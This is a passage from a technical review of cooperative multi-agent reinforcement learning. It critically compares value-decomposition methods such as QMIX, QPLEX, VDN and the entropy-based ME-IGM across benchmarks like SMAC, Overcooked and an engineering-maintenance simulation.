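This control supports choosing exploratory actions by their utilities rather than uniformly at random. It does not support OPT itself, because in the same battle the softmax had a win rate of 73% without OPT and 74% with it. Nearly all of the gain over QMIX there came from the softmax and the entropy objective.

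Two further tests concern the temperature. When the temperature adjusted more slowly, agents stayed more random early in training and did worse at first, but ended with higher returns. Changing the target entropy had little effect, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the method is not sensitive to it. But they tested only team totals of 6.0, 6.5 and 7.0, which are too close together to support a general conclusion.

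In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on three navigation tasks. They trained each method for ten million steps with five seeds, and used a fixed temperature for each run of their own method. In each task, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. The tasks differ in how far the agents start from the landmarks. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

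| Method | Normal starting distance | 1.5 times normal | Twice normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | −111.9 ± 1.6 | −138.4 ± 2.9 | −171.7 ± 3.8 |
| With OPT, α = 0.1 | −116.2 ± 2.7 | −139.0 ± 2.0 | −173.7 ± 3.0 |
| With OPT, α = 0.3 | −114.4 ± 2.0 | −137.4 ± 3.3 | −170.8 ± 3.1 |
| With OPT, α = 1.0 | −111.4 ± 0.9 | −134.9 ± 1.8 | −168.7 ± 4.6 |

Returns rose with the temperature in all three tasks, which fits the idea that randomness helps agents find distant landmarks. At the best temperature, the method's advantage over QMIX was small, between 0.4% and 2.5%, and exceeded the standard deviations only in the middle task. At the lowest temperature, the method did worse than QMIX in every task. The 2026 paper omits these tasks.

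It adds Overcooked in their place, with ten million training steps in each of two kitchens. In Cramped Room the agents must share a small space, and in Asymmetric Advantages each agent is better placed for different parts of the work. ME-QMIX and ME-QPLEX learned much faster than QMIX and QPLEX and earned higher returns early in training. Chen and colleagues ran all four methods themselves, which avoids the problem of copied baselines, but they show the results only as curves. They also did not test a version without OPT, so the early advantage could again come mainly from softmax exploration.

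### Related results from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have independently replicated ME-IGM yet. Other recent work relates to parts of the idea, mostly through theory or constraints applied at other steps.

A result in *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* suggests that policies can learn to order actions correctly without a built-in constraint. When agents train with an entropy bonus until no small change to their policies improves the objective, each agent's most probable action is also the one with the highest expected return, given how its teammates behave. This fits the view that actors misorder actions because they lag behind utilities that are still changing.

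In the 3×3 game, an agent whose partner rarely plays A will correctly rank B higher, so its ranking is of limited use. OPT preserves the order of the utilities, and that order can still favour A if the mixer has learned suitable utilities.

Constraints may also matter less at other links. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) introduced QCoFr, whose mixer uses continued fractions to capture how groups of agents affect the team's value. QCoFr normally enforces IGM, but in three battles from the original StarCraft benchmark, a version without IGM performed as well or slightly better. Methods that drop IGM have to search for the best joint action when they act, often with an extra network. ME-QMIX's unconstrained variant had no such search to make up for a wrong order, which may be why removing the constraint hurt ME-QMIX but not QCoFr.

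The closest relative of OPT needs no learned transformation. When the mixer is a weighted sum of the utilities, each agent can simply scale its utilities by its own mixer weight before the softmax. For such mixers, Xie and colleagues also derive the highest total of average joint value and entropy bonus that any joint policy can reach:

b(s) + α Σ_i log Σ_a exp( w_i(s) Q_i(a) / α )

Here w_i(s) is agent i's non-negative weight, and b(s) does not depend on the actions. Each agent's scaled softmax attains its own term of the sum, so a transformation has no gap to close.

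The same idea would make a useful control for ME-QMIX. The control could replace each agent's learned scale with the slope of the mixer's output with respect to that agent's utility, which QMIX already computes during training. If this performed as well as OPT, the remaining benefit would come from weighting each agent's exploration by its effect on the team, and the method would not need a separate network to learn the weights.

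## How the choice of task decides whether a fix helps

A better mixer, or a better way of fitting one, can help only if an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. The field's test tasks differ greatly in how strong this dependence is. Studies also report conflicting results for the same method on the same task, so the choice of task cannot explain all the differences.

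### How much actions depend on each other

Monotonic mixing can represent a task exactly unless some agent's ranking of its actions changes with its partners' choices. When it does change, the harm depends largely on how much the team loses if one agent departs from the best joint action.

| Task | When an agent's ranking changes | Loss if one agent departs |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 game | A is best only if the partner plays A | 20 (from 8 to −12) |
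| Predator-prey | Trying to capture pays only if a partner also tries | The reward of 10, plus any penalty |
| SMAC and SMACv2 | The best target depends on where teammates are firing | Usually small |
| Overcooked | Entering a narrow passage pays only if the partner stays out | Usually a short delay |
| Football | A pass pays only if a teammate runs to meet it | Anything from nothing to a lost chance |

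The entries for Overcooked and football follow from how the games work, not from measured payoffs.

Tao and colleagues quantify the small loss from a mistake in SMAC, which they say makes the benchmark well suited to monotonic mixers. In the battle of three units against five, each enemy has 150 points of health and shields, so damage accounts for 750 of the maximum return of 1,000. Kills add 50 and victory adds 200. An agent that picks a slightly worse target deals a little less damage and can correct the mistake at the next step.

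They illustrate this with two agents facing three enemies, of which A is the weakest. The numbers are relative values, not returns from a real battle.

| | Agent 2 attacks A | Attacks B | Attacks C | Does not attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 attacks A | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| Attacks B | 1.1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Attacks C | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Does not attack | −0.9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The game is non-monotonic, but attacking A, the right target, already has the highest average payoff against a random partner, at 0.875 compared with 0.775 for B or C. If both agents settle on B anyway, the team gets 2 instead of 2.2, whereas the equivalent mistake in the 3×3 game reduces the payoff from 8 to 0.

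A task can also require close teamwork without being non-monotonic. If two predators must capture prey together to earn a reward of 10 and lose nothing by trying alone, trying is never worse than not trying. This fits the earlier finding that every method did well in predator-prey when lone attempts were not penalized.

### How far tuning carries QMIX

If a monotonic mixer rarely hurts performance on SMAC, the gains that newer methods report there need another explanation. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) found one in the training settings, in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They kept QMIX's mixer monotonic but changed its optimiser, computed its targets over several future steps, and adjusted its network size and exploration schedule, tuning the settings separately for each battle. The table gives the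 best median win rates in five of the battles.

| Battle | QMIX before tuning | QMIX after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 units against 24 | 0% | 100% |
| 6 units against 8 | 0% | 93% |
| 8 mixed units against 9 | 3% | 93% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 56% | 100% |
| 5 marines against 6 | 84% | 90% |

They then tuned the other methods in the same way, using two of the battles to find general settings for each. Over nine hard battles and a predator-prey task, with five runs each, QMIX averaged 94.9%, QPLEX 92.5%, VDN 91.2% and Weighted QMIX 90.5%. These gaps are much smaller than the effect of tuning. Most of QMIX's lead over VDN comes from one battle, which QMIX won 75% of the time and VDN 43%.

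Hu, Harding and colleagues conclude that performance falls as the monotonicity constraint weakens. The averages only partly support this, since VDN has the tightest constraint but scored below QMIX and QPLEX. The predator-prey task was also easy for monotonic mixers, because it rewarded joint captures and its description mentions no penalty for lone attempts. All four methods scored 39 or 40 on it.

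A cleaner test in the same paper uses two actor-critic methods, RIIT and VMIX, whose agents follow separate policies and so do not need IGM. Removing the monotonicity constraint from the value network made both learn more slowly on SMAC. The constraint can therefore help training for reasons other than IGM.

Their explanation is that forcing a weight to be non-negative halves its range, so with N weights the search space shrinks by a factor of 2ᴺ. This factor counts weight settings rather than functions, and many settings produce the same function. In a weighted sum, for example, reversing the sign of both an agent's weight and its utilities leaves the joint value unchanged. The factor is therefore a poor measure of how much easier the search becomes. A simpler possibility is that a non-negative mixer gives every agent a consistent signal, because a good result never lowers the utility of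 an action that contributed to it.

They also argue that SMAC's value splits into one term per agent because its rewards split that way. Each agent can take credit for its own damage, nearby agents can share the reward for a kill, and all agents can share the reward for victory. But if an enemy has 5 health left and two agents each hit it for 5, the team gets credit for 5, not 10, so what one agent contributes depends on what the other does. Tao and colleagues' explanation is more convincing because it accepts that the payoffs are non-monotonic and explains why this does little harm.

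When QMIX fails on a game, Hu, Harding and colleagues suggest changing the rewards. In the 3×3 game with a best payoff of 12, they replaced each −12 with −0.5, and QMIX then chose A. This is a sensible remedy if the designer invented the penalty to guide learning, but it doesn't help if the penalty represents real harm, such as a collision.

### What later evaluations add

In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have relied too heavily on SMAC and football, where the team plays against scripted opponents. They tested 11 algorithms on tasks without opponents, including Overcooked, warehouse work, foraging and box pushing. On these tasks, many algorithms with leading results on SMAC or football did worse than standard methods. QPLEX generally beat QMIX, but both fell behind actor-critic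 methods as the number of agents grew.

The extra coordination these tasks demand does not make them hard for monotonic mixers. In box pushing, two agents can move the valuable large box only together, while either can move a small box alone. Suppose the team reward is 10 for moving the large box and 1 for each small box. Switching from a small box to the large one adds 9 to the team reward if the partner is at the large box and subtracts 1 otherwise, so which action ranks higher depends on the partner. Yet against a partner who picks either kind at random, choosing the large box averages 5.5 and choosing a small one averages 1.5. The action with the higher average is therefore also part of the best joint action, as in the SMAC example.

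QMIX can also do poorly for reasons unrelated to monotonicity. *PairVDN* (2025) reports that with 16 agents on a task called Box Jump, QMIX became unstable and scored 1.03, while VDN scored 1.22 to 1.26. The paper's own method, which combines values for pairs of agents and is not monotonic, kept the agents better coordinated in long episodes. The paper presents this as a weakness of monotonic decomposition, but monotonicity cannot explain why QMIX did worse than VDN, because VDN is also monotonic and is more restricted than QMIX.

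Switching the dependence between actions on and off within one task would give better evidence. In *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, Flavin and Sen (2026) built tasks that allow this, mostly for a single agent that makes several choices at once. In their shooting task, the agent selects a target and separately chooses where to aim. A shot counts in the dependent version only if it hits the selected target, while in the independent version the selection doesn't affect whether a shot counts. They found that a QPLEX-style monotonic mixer did not improve on a simpler shared network in simple single-agent settings.

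### Why the verdict on QPLEX keeps changing

QPLEX is the best-known IGM-complete mixer, so its results ought to show whether the extra freedom is useful. They vary widely.

| Study | Tasks | Result for QPLEX |
|---|---|---|
| The original QPLEX paper | 17 SMAC battles | Highest average win rate, by at least 10 points |
| Hu, Harding and colleagues | 9 SMAC battles and predator-prey | 2.4 points below QMIX |
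| Tao and colleagues | SMAC | Best in one battle and worst in three (QMIX: best in three, worst in one) |
| Baisero and colleagues | SMACv2 | Above QMIX by return, below it by win rate |
| The ME-IGM paper, with copied baselines | 15 SMACv2 battles | 34.2% average win rate, against 43.0% for QMIX |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Tasks without opponents | Generally above QMIX |

Differences between tasks cannot explain the first three rows, which all use SMAC. Tuning is the most likely cause there, since it raised QMIX's win rate from near zero to near 100% on some maps. The same setting can also have opposite effects in different code. Hu, Harding and colleagues recommend targets computed over several steps, whereas Tao and colleagues found that such targets ruined performance in the battle of five marines against six and did not measurably help elsewhere.

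Researchers also use the name QPLEX for different mixers. Hu, Harding and colleagues cut the QPLEX mixer from 476,000 parameters to 152,000 to bring it closer to QMIX's 41,000. Common implementations compute the weights from the global state alone, which makes the mixer incomplete. Flavin and Sen's version requires the joint value to rise with every advantage and leaves out the weights that depend on the joint action. QPLEX needs those weights to represent the 3×3 game, so a null result for this version is not evidence against the original.

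Even the reward can differ between studies. The original SMAC code takes the absolute value of rewards, so a team can earn more by letting enemies recover and damaging them again. Tao and colleagues removed this feature.

The number of runs matters most for unstable methods. Tao and colleagues found that QPLEX sometimes did very well in a battle but its typical run lagged behind, and Baisero and colleagues found it unstable in two of nine scenarios. With five or six runs, one or two good ones can change its ranking. A 2.4-point deficit over five runs is therefore weak evidence that QPLEX's extra freedom does harm, and the original 10-point lead is weak evidence that SMAC requires that freedom.

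### Maintaining systems with spare parts

In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (March 2026) directly varied the dependence between agents and compared the agents with a near-optimal central planner. They simulated a system of four deteriorating components, each maintained by one agent. At every step, an agent can inspect its component, repair it or do nothing. Repairs cost between 30 and 90 and inspections between 3 and 8. The team also pays 4 for sending anyone out, plus 750 times the probability that the system fails.

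The system has four components and works as long as at least k of them work. When k is 4, every component is essential, as in a chain. When k is 1, three components are spares, and whether a repair is worthwhile depends heavily on what the other agents do.

A two-agent version shows how this affects value decomposition. Both components have failed, repairs cost 50 and 30, and system failure costs 240.

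| Agent 1, agent 2 | Both components needed | One component enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither repairs | −240 | −240 |
| Only agent 1 repairs | −290 | −50 |
| Only agent 2 repairs | −270 | −30 |
| Both repair | −80 | −80 |

Bhustali and colleagues prove that VDN, fitted to all four joint actions equally, makes both agents repair whether the system needs both components or only one. When it needs both, agent 1 gains 190 by repairing if agent 2 also repairs and loses 50 if agent 2 does not. When it needs only one, these outcomes are reversed. VDN learns only the average gain, which in both systems is 70 for agent 1 and 90 for agent 2. Because both averages are positive, both agents repair, which is right in the first system but wastes 50 in the second.

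Their argument about QMIX is weaker. They show that a monotonic mixer cannot reproduce the payoffs when one component is enough, and infer that it cannot represent the best joint action. But the agents do choose that action if repairing has the highest utility for agent 2 and the lowest for agent 1. A monotonic mixer also cannot reproduce the payoffs when both components are needed, because agent 1's ranking changes in that case too.

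The exact fit supports their conclusion for evenly spread data. In both systems, the best monotonic fit ranks repairing first for both agents, with a squared error of about 1,267. When both components are needed, the best joint action keeps its correct value and the error falls on the three bad ones. The error falls instead on the three good joint actions when one component is enough, and the fit gives all three the same value.

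As in the earlier games, the data changes once the agents stop acting at random. If only agent 2 repairs and each agent explores with ε = 0.05, agent 1 loses 44 on average by repairing as well. VDN and an exact monotonic fit then both keep the best joint action. The two-agent game therefore shows why early training favors the wrong actions, but not why the agents would keep choosing them.

In the full system, Bhustali and colleagues trained each method ten times. The table shows how far the best run's cost exceeded the central planner's. DDQN is a single learner that chooses the joint action. DCMAC's agents see everything but choose their actions separately. IACC and MAPPO train separate policies with a shared value estimate. The fixed rule schedules inspections and repairs, with its settings optimised for each system.

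| Method | k = 4 | k = 3 | k = 2 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 0.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| DCMAC | 0.3% | 2.4% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| IACC | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| MAPPO | 0.1% | 2.1% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| QMIX | 0.0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 12.5% |
| VDN | −0.1% | 1.8% | 7.5% | 15.4% |
| Fixed rule | 22.1% | 18.0% | 15.0% | 39.2% |

Across the seven methods whose agents choose separately, the average excess rose from 0.3% at k = 4 to 10.3% at k = 1. The same trend appeared in smaller systems and with a lower failure penalty. All the learning methods still beat the fixed rule.

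At k = 1, the central planner maintains the two components that are cheapest to repair and lets the others fail. IACC's best agents similarly repaired those two components every five steps at staggered times, although neither agent could see the other's component. Because these agents used only local information, hidden information can account for at most 6.3 points of QMIX's 12.5% excess. IACC and QMIX trained for the same number of steps, and MAPPO trained for eight times as many.

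These figures probably understate the losses, because they describe the best of ten runs. At k = 1, the median QMIX run cost about 20% more than the planner's policy, compared with about 10% for IACC. The planner also ran out of time before proving its policy optimal, and the true optimum could be up to 13% cheaper.

DCMAC's result suggests that full information is not enough if agents choose their actions separately. Its best run maintained only one component. But four of the ten runs of another centralized learner ended at almost the same cost, so part of the difficulty comes from the task's local optima.

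The study did not include QPLEX, Weighted QMIX or any other method designed for non-monotonic tasks. It identifies a practical problem where such a method could help, but does not test whether one would.

### Choosing who talks to whom

*Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) also applies monotonic mixing to teams of language models. Its method, ACTS, trains a small network to decide how the agents communicate, while the language models stay fixed. In each round, an agent can send to or receive from either everyone or selected partners, work alone, or drop out. The team's reward is its task score minus a penalty for the text it generates.

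ACTS combines the agents' utilities in a weighted sum whose weights are never negative and depend on the situation and on which agents are currently connected to each other. With three agents on nine sets of coding, reasoning and mathematics problems, it averaged 75.0% with one language model and 69.4% with another. Agent Q-Mix, an earlier system that uses QMIX's mixer, averaged 71.8% and 63.2%. ACTS also used about 15% less text with the first model and 14% less with the second. With the first model, ACTS led by only one problem on each of three of the four mathematics competitions.

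Communication choices plausibly depend on one another, much as repairs do. In ACTS, a message passes if either the sender chooses to send it or the receiver asks for it. Agent 2 may benefit from asking agent 1 for a message if agent 1 is not sending. But if agent 1 is already sending to everyone, agent 2 gains nothing by asking and could have used the round to send something itself.

The main comparison does not test whether this dependence matters, because both learned systems use monotonic mixers. ACTS also changes how agents select partners and what information the mixer receives about the connections. Its higher scores show that learned communication can work with a monotonic mixer, but they do not show that agents can learn the best choices with one. Training the same system with an IGM-complete mixer would test this more directly.
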